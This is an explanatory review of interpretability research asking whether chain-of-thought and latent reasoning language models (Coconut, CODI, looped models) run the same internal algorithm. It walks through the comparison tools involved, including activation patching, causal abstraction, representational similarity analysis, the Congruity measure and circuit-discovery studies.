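# Whether chain-of-thought models and latent reasoning models learn the same internal algorithm

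## The ways a model can be given room to think

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Many of them answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought (CoT). Writing takes time, and researchers have also built latent reasoning models, which pass internal vectors forward where a chain-of-thought model would pass words.

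Models that write out their reasoning and models that reason silently can score almost the same. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, compared versions of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on arithmetic word problems. The version that wrote its steps got 41.6% right using 31 tokens per problem on average, and a version that reasoned silently got 42.2% right using about 12. Both started from the same pretrained weights, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether they compute their answers in the same way. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, ask whether different forms of intermediate computation rely on the same underlying mechanism. The form of that computation is called the model's reasoning style, and the network architecture that the compared models share is called their backbone.

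### Two small tasks

Two datasets recur in this research, largely because both supply worked solutions to train on. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. In each puzzle, the model must use a list of "is a" facts to decide which of two categories an entity belongs to. One example has 23 facts and the question "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The answer is lempus, which follows from three of the facts: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. The other twenty lead to dead ends, concern other entities, or lead to the same answer by a longer route.

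The puzzle is a search through a graph. Each name is a node, each fact is an arrow, and the right answer is the category that the arrows connect to Tom. ProsQA graphs average 23 nodes and 36 arrows, and the shortest route averages 3.8 steps. Guessing gets half the answers right.

GSM8k-Aug is a dataset of arithmetic word problems. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an expansion of GSM8k, a collection of school-level problems, to about 385,000 examples with the help of GPT-4. The solutions are reduced to bare equations. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is written as 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70.

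### How a transformer handles a question

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers.

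Each layer has two components: attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. The attention heads bring in information only from the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector for "Tom" in the question can take in information from "Tom is a terpus" further back. The MLP then transforms each vector separately. Both components add their output to the vector already at that position, and interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream.

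After the last layer, an output step scores every token in the vocabulary, and the model emits one. The model then appends that token to its input and runs again to get the next one. Each layer keeps the vectors that its attention heads use (the "keys" and "values") in a key/value cache, so the model does not recompute the earlier positions.

This design limits how much a model can compute before it answers. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Think before you speak* that after K tokens of text, a model has exactly K vectors per layer to work with when it chooses the next token. Information also travels only upward through the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in.

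### What enters at each extra position

A direct-answer model has no room for intermediate steps between the question and the answer. It has to find the route to "lempus" while processing the question about Tom and the few words of its reply.

A chain-of-thought model writes "Tom is a terpus" and the other two facts before answering. At each position it chooses one token, looks up that token's input vector (its embedding), and uses it as the input at the next position. Tom is also a dumpus, and if the model's final-layer vector favoured "terpus" only slightly over "dumpus", that information is lost, because the embedding of "terpus" is the same however narrowly the token was chosen.

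Goyal and colleagues gave models extra positions by appending copies of a pause token, a single learned vector, and ignoring the model's output until the last copy. Ten pauses after the question about Tom would give every layer ten more vectors to compute with. The pause token holds no information about Tom, so these vectors can only get it through attention. Results from late layers don't return to the bottom of the stack, so pauses make the computation wider but not deeper. Using pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning improved a one-billion-parameter model on eight of nine tasks, though its accuracy on GSM8k rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses in fine-tuning alone gave mixed results.

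Latent steps do send late-layer results back to the first layer. In Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), the method Hao and colleagues proposed, a special token switches the model into latent mode. The final-layer vector at each position then becomes the input at the next, without the model choosing a word in between. On the question about Tom, a fully trained Coconut model takes six such steps, then writes its answer in ordinary text. The vector can preserve the model's near-tie between "terpus" and "dumpus", and Hao and colleagues suggest that a latent step can therefore explore several routes in parallel.

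CODI, the method of Shen and colleagues, uses almost the same loop as Coconut, but sends each vector through a two-layer MLP before feeding it back. Let h be the final-layer vector at one position. For the next input, chain of thought uses the embedding of a token chosen from h, a pause-token model uses a fixed vector p, Coconut uses h itself, and CODI uses MLP(h). *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers versions of Coconut and CODI built on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

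Looped models get extra computation by running the same layers repeatedly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a family called Ouro that runs its whole stack of layers up to four times before predicting a token. The question about Tom gains no positions; the vectors already there pass through the layers again. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which examines eight looped models, traces the idea directly to chain of thought. Looping changes how the layers connect, so a looped model and an ordinary transformer do not strictly share a backbone. Coconut and CODI therefore allow a cleaner comparison with written reasoning.

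### What each style learns from

Models that reason differently are usually also trained on different signals. A chain-of-thought model is trained on every token of a written solution, while direct-answer and pause-token models are typically trained only on questions and answers. Ouro is trained on ordinary next-token prediction, with a loss computed after every loop, and a learned gate determines when it stops looping.

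Coconut begins as a chain-of-thought model, and training replaces its written steps with latent steps in stages. For the puzzle about Tom, training starts on the full written solution. In the next stage, one latent step replaces "Tom is a terpus", and the model has to predict the two remaining sentences and the answer. Then a second latent step replaces "Every terpus is a brimpus", and so on until no text remains before the answer. Hao and colleagues used one latent step per written step on ProsQA and two on arithmetic. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a latent step has to help predict that text but doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced.

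CODI drops the stages and has one network play two parts. As teacher it learns to write the solution and the answer. As student it takes six latent steps and then answers. A third loss pulls the two together at a single place, the colon in "The answer is:", by penalising the difference between the student's vector and the teacher's in every layer:

L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(match)

The matching term adjusts only the student's side. Shen and colleagues also cut the last equation from the teacher's solution. If 30+40=70 stayed in Carmen's trace, the teacher could copy the 70, and its vector at the colon would contain little reasoning for the student to learn. On GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% on GSM8k, but only 24.5% without the matching term and 31.7% with the last equation left in.

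A Coconut model differs from a direct-answer model in two ways, because it uses latent steps and was trained with written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that some latent models also make more passes over the training data than their chain-of-thought counterparts. Hao and colleagues trained three styles of GPT-2 model both on answers alone and with written steps removed in stages, which makes it possible to partly separate the effects of latent steps and written solutions.

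| What follows the question | Training signal | GSM8k accuracy (%) | ProsQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Nothing | Staged removal of written steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Pause tokens | Answers only | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Pause tokens | Staged removal of written steps | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Latent steps | Answers only | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Latent steps | Staged removal of written steps | 34.1 | 97.0 |
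| Written steps | Full written solutions | 42.9 | 77.5 |

On ProsQA, staged training accounts for nearly all of the difference in scores. It adds about 20 points whichever style the model uses, and with it the three styles finish within 1.5 points of one another. On arithmetic, latent steps beat pause tokens by ten points under the same schedule, so the vectors fed back seem to contribute something. Neither column shows which algorithm any of these models runs.

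The mismatch can also go the other way. Cheng and Zhang trained their chain-of-thought model with written solutions and their latent models without any, so a difference between those models could come from the reasoning style, the supervision or both.

### Tools for looking inside

To compare algorithms, researchers have to examine the vectors themselves. The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the computation and puts it through the model's output step, which produces a ranking of possible next words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used this method on the latent steps of a Coconut model solving Carmen's problem and found that 30 ranked first at one step, 40 at a later one, and 70 later still. The method can miss information that the vector holds in another form, and a word that ranks high at one layer may have no effect on the answer.

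Linear probes can detect information in a vector even if it doesn't resemble a word. A probe is a small classifier, little more than a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Researchers train it to predict a fact, such as whether "brimpus" lies within two steps of Tom. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the vector contains that fact in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

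Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations (its internal vectors). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Suppose one fact in Tom's puzzle changes, so that every brimpus is a scrompus and the right answer flips. A researcher can save the second latent vector from the altered puzzle, insert it into a run on the original, and see whether the model's answer flips too. If it does, that vector was enough to change the answer. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have found the relevant fact elsewhere, for example by attending to the original question in its cache.

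### Why the algorithms might match, and why they might not

The main reason to expect chain-of-thought and latent reasoning models to learn the same algorithm is their training. They often share a backbone, a dataset and a set of right answers, and the standard latent methods rely heavily on written reasoning. Coconut starts by training the model to write out its steps, and CODI trains its student to match the vector its teacher reaches after reading a written solution. It would not be surprising if the latent models learned a silent version of the same steps, but neither method requires this. Coconut's latent steps have to support the text that follows them, CODI's have to produce a good vector at the colon before the answer, and more than one procedure could do either job.

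The argument that the two kinds of model learn different algorithms starts from how much information each can pass forward at each step. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a written token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden vector with 2,560 entries of 16 bits each holds about 40,960. This ratio of roughly 2,700 to one exaggerates the practical difference, because a trained model may use little of a vector's capacity. A chain-of-thought model can also use attention to read the cached vectors at every position where it wrote something. Its information is restricted to a token only when the last layer's output is fed back to the first layer. At that point it has to choose a word, such as "terpus" or "dumpus", while a Coconut model can continue without choosing.

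## What it means for two models to solve a task in the same way

Two models with the same score can get different questions right. The two GPT-2 models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared each solved fewer than half of the arithmetic problems, so in principle they could have solved entirely different ones.

Two models can agree at four levels. They can give the same answers to ordinary test questions, make the same errors on unfamiliar ones, represent their inputs in the same way, or run the same algorithm. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next, as a task much simpler than Tom's puzzle shows.

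### Sorting and counting

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a task called permutation detection, where a model must decide whether a list of n numbers contains every number from 1 to n. With n = 3, the list [3, 1, 2] passes and [1, 2, 2] fails. A program can solve the task by sorting the list and comparing the result with [1, 2, 3]. It can also check for duplicates, because three numbers between 1 and 3 with no repeats must include 1, 2 and 3.

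The sorting program and the duplicate program give the same answer on all 27 lists that use only the numbers 1 to 3. They disagree on [1, 2, 7], which the sorting program rejects because it doesn't match [1, 2, 3], while the duplicate program accepts it because it has no repeats. Two procedures that agree on familiar puzzles may likewise give different answers on harder ones, so researchers test reasoning models on puzzles with longer routes than any in training.

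With an added range check, the duplicate program would also reject [1, 2, 7], and the two programs would agree on every list, but their intermediate values would still differ. One of Sun and Toneva's counting programs replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks the counts for repeats. It turns [3, 1, 2] into [2, 0, 1] and [2, 3, 1] into [1, 2, 0], whereas sorting turns both lists into [1, 2, 3].

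Two models can also have matching representations but use different algorithms. Suppose both compute the sorted list and the counts, but one takes its answer from the sorted list and the other from the counts. A researcher who only recorded their vectors would find the same information in both. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to alter the sorted list inside each model and see which answer changed. Trained models can also contain information they don't need. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that removing the latent steps from several models lowered their accuracy on arithmetic but left it unchanged on a graph task. A pattern in the latent steps would therefore not explain the models' answers on the graph task.

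Whether two algorithms count as the same depends on how detailed the description is. Sun and Toneva wrote four programs that sort numbers and then check them for different properties. One checks that the gaps between neighbouring numbers are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. All four count as the same algorithm when described as "sort, then check", but as different algorithms when described line by line.

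A researcher has to choose a level of detail before comparing two models. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent, because both fit the description "take the input and return the right answer". For the puzzle about Tom, a useful level might be "keep track of which categories Tom can reach after each step", which leaves out the attention heads that do the tracking.

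### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies it to neural networks and works through a small example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the answer is "false", because only the first pair matches.

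The analysis starts with a high-level algorithm, written as named variables with a rule for each. Here X1 to X4 are the four shapes. Y1 records whether X1 equals X2, Y2 records whether X3 equals X4, and the answer Z records whether Y1 equals Y2.

The next step is to map these variables to the network's activations. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand, with two input neurons per shape and eight neurons in its first hidden layer. Their mapping assigns the first four hidden neurons to Y1 and the other four to Y2. It also includes a translation rule that specifies which activity patterns count as "true" and "false" for each variable. Each variable has its own group of neurons, and the mapping leaves out neurons with no counterpart in the algorithm.

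The researcher then tests the mapping with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose effect the algorithm predicts. For example, the base input might be triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the source input might be square, triangle, triangle, triangle. On the base input, Y1 is true and Y2 is false, so the answer is "false". On the source input, Y1 is false. Copying that value into the algorithm's run on the base input makes Y1 and Y2 both false, which changes the answer to "true". Copying the activations of the four matching neurons from the network's source run into its base run should therefore change the network's answer to "true" as well.

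With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable. The hand-built network passes every test. The formal condition is that, for every intervention i that the mapping covers,

τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i))

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, and "run" gives the values of all the variables after an intervention. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on neurons into the matching intervention on those variables. The condition holds if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

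A trained network rarely gives the same output as the algorithm after every intervention, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the two outputs match. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the base and source inputs are identical, so the swap changes nothing.

A trained network may also spread Y1 across all eight neurons instead of keeping it in four. To handle this, Geiger and colleagues first learn a rotation of the activations that lines up each variable with its own set of directions, then swap values along those directions. This is useful for comparing models because two separately trained networks need not store a variable in the same neurons.

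The mapping can't be too flexible, however. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can make any network count as implementing an algorithm. A high interchange score is stronger evidence when the mapping is simple, such as a rotation, and when researchers test it on inputs they didn't use to choose it.

To compare the models, a researcher could test one algorithm against both, with a separate mapping for each. On the puzzle about Tom, the algorithm might include a variable for everything exactly one step from him, which includes "terpus" and "dumpus". This variable might map to the first latent vector in a Coconut model, and to the vectors at the first written sentence in a chain-of-thought model. If both mappings passed, the models would share the algorithm at that level of detail. If the chain-of-thought model kept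 only "terpus", its mapping would fail, which would suggest that the two models search differently. The main limitation is that the researcher has to think of the right algorithm first.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain regions, species and computer models. They give each system the same set of inputs and record its internal activity for each one. They then build a dissimilarity matrix for each system, in which each entry measures how much the activity differs between two inputs. Finally, they correlate the two systems' matrices. *Representational geometry* points out that comparing the matrices removes the need to work out which neuron in one system corresponds to which unit in the other.

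The sorting and counting programs are a small example. For each program, the table shows how many positions in the intermediate values differ between each pair of three lists.

| Pair of inputs | After sorting | After counting smaller numbers |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] and [3, 1, 2] | 0 | 3 |
| [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 2] | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2] | 1 | 2 |

Sorting makes one pair identical, while counting puts that same pair furthest apart. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.87, although a real comparison would need far more than three pairs. Researchers usually use Spearman's rank correlation because it compares only the order of the distances and so, as *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* notes, doesn't require a linear relationship between the matrices.

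RSA suits comparisons between models that differ in width or in the length of their thinking phases, because the size of the matrix depends only on the number of inputs. A hundred puzzles give a 100-by-100 matrix whether the vectors come from one of six latent steps or one of forty written tokens.

Cheng and Zhang use RSA to compare each model with an algorithm instead of comparing the models directly. Their algorithm searches forward through the graph. It starts with the entity in the question and repeatedly follows every arrow out of the current nodes. They call the set of nodes reached after exactly d steps the frontier at depth d:

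F(0) = {start}

F(d+1) = every node with an arrow from some node in F(d)

For Tom, F(0) contains only Tom, F(1) includes "terpus" and "dumpus", and F(2) includes "brimpus". A node stays in the frontier at the next step only if a route of the new length also leads to it, so the frontier differs from the set of all nodes reached so far.

Cheng and Zhang write each frontier as a row of ones and zeros, with one entry per node label, and measure how much the frontiers differ between every pair of puzzles. They do the same for the model's vectors at each thinking position. They then correlate the two sets of differences for every combination of depth and position, which produces a grid. If the model searches forward, the strongest correlations should form a rough diagonal, with greater depths matching later positions. The method doesn't assume that the second latent step corresponds to the second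 step in the graph.

A score called diagonality summarises each grid, in which each row covers one depth. It ranks the correlations within each row, from 1 for the best position to 0 for the worst, and then adds up the ranks along three paths. S(fixed) uses the single position that does best across all the rows, S(best) uses each row's own best position, and S(forward) uses the best path that never moves back to an earlier position.

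diagonality = (S(forward) − S(fixed)) / (S(best) − S(fixed))

A score of 1 means that a path that never moves back can reach the best position in every row, and a score of 0 means that such a path does no better than staying at one position. Cheng and Zhang found the highest scores in their latent models, but the measure ignores the strength of the correlations. A row whose correlations range from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as much as one whose correlations range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the score can only be interpreted alongside the raw grid.

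The comparison also depends on which positions it covers. Cheng and Zhang use the latent vectors for the latent models, but only the first 21 tokens of each proof for the chain-of-thought model, because the shortest proof in their sample was 21 tokens long. This leaves out the rest of any longer proof, so a chain-of-thought model could track the search to the end and still show only the beginning of a diagonal.

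RSA can't show that a model uses the information RSA detects. A correlation with the frontier might come from something else that varies with it. For example, puzzles with similar facts about Tom tend to have similar frontiers, so a model that stored those facts without searching could still show some correlation. A low correlation doesn't show that the frontier is absent, because the frontier might occupy a small part of a vector whose other contents dominate the distances. The choice of inputs can also make the analysis impossible. If every list in the permutation task were a true permutation, they would all sort to the same list, so every distance between the sorted lists would be zero and the correlation couldn't be computed.

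### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva propose a method based on the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The method doesn't require guessing the algorithm. They compare whole sets of networks because a network can fit several descriptions, each of which can fit many networks.

Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample from the set. They look for components of a model that don't affect its answers on the task and alter them, producing a variant that should still run the same algorithm. If two models share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be at least as hard to distinguish from the second model as from other variants of the first.

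Their procedure, Congruity, takes two models, h1 and h2, and a number of rounds, n:

1. Set a running total s to zero.
2. Draw two versions of h1, called A and A*, and two versions of h2, called B and B*.
3. Add 1 to s if A is at least as close to A* as it is to B.
4. Add 1 to s if B is at least as close to B* as it is to A.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until n rounds are complete.
6. Return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

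To measure how close two networks are, Sun and Toneva run both on the same inputs and collect their hidden vectors. They find the linear map that best turns one network's vectors into the other's, measure the remaining error, and repeat this in the opposite direction. The distance d is the larger of the two errors. Rotating a network's vectors therefore does not change d, and the two networks can have different widths.

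With many rounds, the result approaches

Congruity = 1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|

where p1 is the probability that d(A, A*) is smaller than d(A, B), and p2 is the probability that d(B, B*) is smaller than d(B, A). If the two sets of variants are the same, each comparison is a coin toss. Both probabilities are then one half, and the score is 1. If every version is closer to its own relative, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a score of 0.3.

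The formula uses only the sum of the two probabilities, so it can miss differences between the two sets of variants. Suppose the variants of h1 are tightly clustered and those of h2 are scattered widely around them. Then p1 could be close to 1 and p2 close to 0, which gives a score near 1 even though the sets are clearly different. Reporting p1 and p2 separately would reveal this.

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on permutation detection with lists of ten numbers, where they knew the right answer. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and converted each one into a transformer. They then produced 100 variants of each transformer, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. To keep the algorithm fixed, they trained the variants to respond to interchange interventions as the original program would. All 600 models reached at least 96% accuracy.

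Variants of the same program had high congruity with one another. Across different programs, average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. An intermediate score makes sense for the sorting programs, which share their main step but check the result in different ways. This is good evidence that congruity can distinguish algorithms with nearly identical accuracy, at least in small networks built to implement a clear algorithm.

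The second test used pretrained models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found that models in the GPT-2 family share one mechanism for this task and models in the Pythia family share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of unimportant attention heads with outputs from a sentence with the names swapped. They then compared the models' vectors on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 across them.

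This matches the circuit studies and holds for models from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. But it is weaker evidence than the permutation test, because different organisations trained the two families on different text, so the families might have different representations even if they used the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

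Congruity scores are hard to compare across experiments. In a third test, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word in ordinary text with how it labels parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48, slightly higher than the average between different sorting programs. A score of 0.48 between two reasoning styles would therefore mean little without reference scores from the same experiment, such as the congruity between two chain-of-thought models trained from different random starting weights.

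### What a comparison of reasoning styles would need

Sun and Toneva test only models that answer without a thinking phase. Their theory makes several assumptions that fit such models better than models that reason in steps. It assumes that the two models being compared have similar outputs, that small changes to a circuit cause only limited changes in its representations, and that those representations reveal the parts of the circuit that matter. It also works best when a linear map can recover the model's output from the vectors at every layer, and the vectors from the output.

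These assumptions enter a lower bound that Sun and Toneva prove on ε, the distance between two algorithms:

ε ≥ (d − (δ1 + δ2 + Δ)) / (L + 1)

Here d is the distance between the two models' representations, and Δ is the largest difference between their outputs. The terms δ1 and δ2 measure how badly the linear maps between vectors and outputs fit in each model, and L measures how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the representations. If the δ terms are large, the right-hand side falls below zero, and the bound no longer shows that the algorithms differ.

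This is likely to happen if a researcher treats each latent step as one stage of the computation. After one step on Tom's puzzle, a model may have found "terpus" and "dumpus" but not yet "lempus". A linear map can't recover an answer the model hasn't computed, so δ would be large for the early steps, which matter most for comparing how two models search.

The researcher would also have to decide what counts as the output. After the question, a chain-of-thought model produces the first word of its reasoning, and a Coconut model produces a latent vector. Their outputs are comparable only at the final answer, so the researcher would have to treat the whole computation from question to answer as a single function.

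Variants are also harder to make for chain-of-thought models. An attention head may have no effect on the final answer but still change the wording or length of the reasoning. The variant's positions would then no longer line up with the original's. The researcher could force every variant to use the original text, but the model would no longer be choosing which fact to write next, and that choice is part of the algorithm.

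The hardest decision is which written token to match with which latent step. Coconut's training suggests a starting point, because on ProsQA each latent step replaces one written sentence. But a sentence such as "Tom is a terpus" contains several tokens. At "a", the chain-of-thought model produces the final-layer vector it uses to predict "terpus". This vector has the same role as a latent step. At "terpus", the model has that word as input and can use it to find the next fact. If Coconut's latent vector still represents both "terpus" and "dumpus", it may resemble the vector at "a" much more than the one at "terpus".

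The correspondence also becomes less exact by the end of training, when Coconut uses the same number of latent steps for every puzzle, however short the route. Comparing the models just before the answer would avoid the problem, but it would leave out the search. It would also prove very little for CODI, because CODI's training already matches the two vectors at that point. It would be fairer to try several ways of matching tokens to latent steps and report whether the result depends on the choice.

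## How circuits are compared, and how much they vary anyway

Researchers can avoid some of these matching problems by comparing circuits instead of the vectors at each position. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on one task. If a chain-of-thought model and a latent reasoning model solved Tom's puzzle with the same circuit, that would be good evidence that they run the same algorithm. Different circuits would be much weaker evidence that the algorithms differ, because two searches for a circuit in a single model can also return different results.

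### Finding and scoring a circuit

A circuit search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes if the later one can read what the earlier one added to the residual stream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counted 80,581 edges in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, far too many to test every combination.

They looked for the circuit behind a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should then predict the sixth. Earlier work had found how transformers do this. Some attention heads record which word came just before each position, and others, called induction heads, use those records to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

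The search method, ACDC, dates from 2023 and works by pruning. It needs a corrupted copy of each prompt, in which random words replace the repeated five, so that there is no longer a pattern to continue. It then does the following:

1. Start with every edge in the circuit.
2. Take one edge and replace the activation it carries with the activation it would carry on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold τ, drop the edge and leave it corrupted. Otherwise restore it.
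4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining edges.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely. At the thresholds Bayat Makou and colleagues chose, ACDC kept 30.9% of the edges in a 70-million-parameter model and 2.8% in a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

They scored each circuit in four ways. Here E is the set of all edges and C is the circuit:

faithfulness = average KL(full model's output ‖ output with only C intact)

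sufficiency = accuracy with only C intact

necessity = accuracy with C corrupted and everything else intact

minimality = |C| / |E|

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a perfectly faithful circuit scores zero. A necessary circuit also has a necessity score near zero, because the model fails without it. In models above 70 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Corrupting the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the rest.

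Necessity is harder to judge for a single component. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that when an important attention head is removed, backup heads can compensate by contributing more. A head can therefore seem unnecessary when it is removed, even if it contributes to the intact model's output.

The scores also depend on what "only C intact" means. Edge-level scoring keeps only the chosen edges intact. Source-level scoring, which is more common, keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one chosen edge, so it restores many connections that the search had removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored one set of edges both ways. Accuracy was 22 points higher with source-level scoring in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. A published circuit with a high source-level score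 may therefore be missing much of what the model needs.

### Ways to compare two circuits

The simplest comparison counts shared edges. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

J = |C1 ∩ C2| / |C1 ∪ C2|

Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The index needs a baseline because large circuits overlap by chance. If each circuit were a random 20% of the model's edges, the expected index would be about 0.11, and if each were a random 2.8%, it would be about 0.014.

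Counting shared edges makes sense only if "layer 2, head 3" refers to comparable parts of both models. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so the numbering is arbitrary. If two models were trained from different random weights, head 3 in one may do the job of head 5 in the other. The GPT-2 models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared started from the same pretrained weights, so their numbering matches, although fine-tuning could have given the same head a different job in each model. For models trained from scratch, researchers can compare what the heads do, for example by checking whether both models contain induction heads.

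Researchers use a transfer test to check whether the difference between two circuits matters. They find a circuit on one kind of input and measure its accuracy on another. For example, they could find a circuit on puzzles with three-step routes and test it on puzzles with five-step routes. This is straightforward within a single model, but a test between two models has to keep the same named edges in both, which again requires a common starting point.

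Cross-model activation patching copies a vector from one model into another. A researcher could save a latent vector from a Coconut model while it solves the altered version of Tom's puzzle, insert it into a chain-of-thought model solving the original, and see whether the second model's answer flips. If the two models started from the same weights, their vectors may be similar enough for this to work directly. Otherwise the researcher first has to learn a map from one model's vectors to the other's, and a failed patch might only mean that the map was poor.

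Model stitching compares whole sections of networks. It connects the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, then measures the accuracy of the combination. High accuracy shows that the late layers can use the information the early layers produce. It doesn't show that the two models process this information in the same way, and a powerful connecting layer could do part of the task itself. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) lists stitching among several comparison methods and questions whether they measure the right thing, since networks may learn similar features in different ways.

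A crosscoder is a separate network that compares two models by learning to reconstruct both models' vectors from one list of features, with only a few features active at a time. Each feature has its own direction in each model. If a feature for "Tom can reach brimpus" helped to reconstruct both models' vectors, both would contain that information. If its direction in one model had almost zero length, the feature would seem to belong only to the other model. But training the crosscoder to use few features can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Training also requires matched positions, so researchers must still decide which token corresponds to which latent step. Like RSA, a crosscoder finds information without showing that either model uses it.

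### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much one can infer from a difference between circuits by changing the words in the copying task but not the task itself. They sorted words into four bands by how often they appeared in Pythia's training data and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sampling new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

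The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. The table shows the overlap and the circuits' accuracy on their own band and on the others.

| Model size | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band (%) | Accuracy on other bands (%) |
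|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42 | 39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92 | 90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96 | 95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93 | 90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88 | 86 |

The gaps in overlap are statistically reliable but much smaller than the variation among circuits within a band. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same band. Each circuit still worked almost equally well on the words used in the other searches, keeping 99% to 102% of its original accuracy, so most of the structural variation had little effect on performance.

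Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern phantom specialization, meaning that circuits differ between conditions without a matching difference in what they compute. They attribute it to models often having several routes that can do the same job. ACDC has to select among these routes, and a small change in the input can change the selection. Each removal also affects the next test, so an early selection can influence many later ones.

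Most of the useful computation was common to the different bands. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict. In the largest model, the edges that met this requirement recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, probably because the searches had chosen different but equally good routes.

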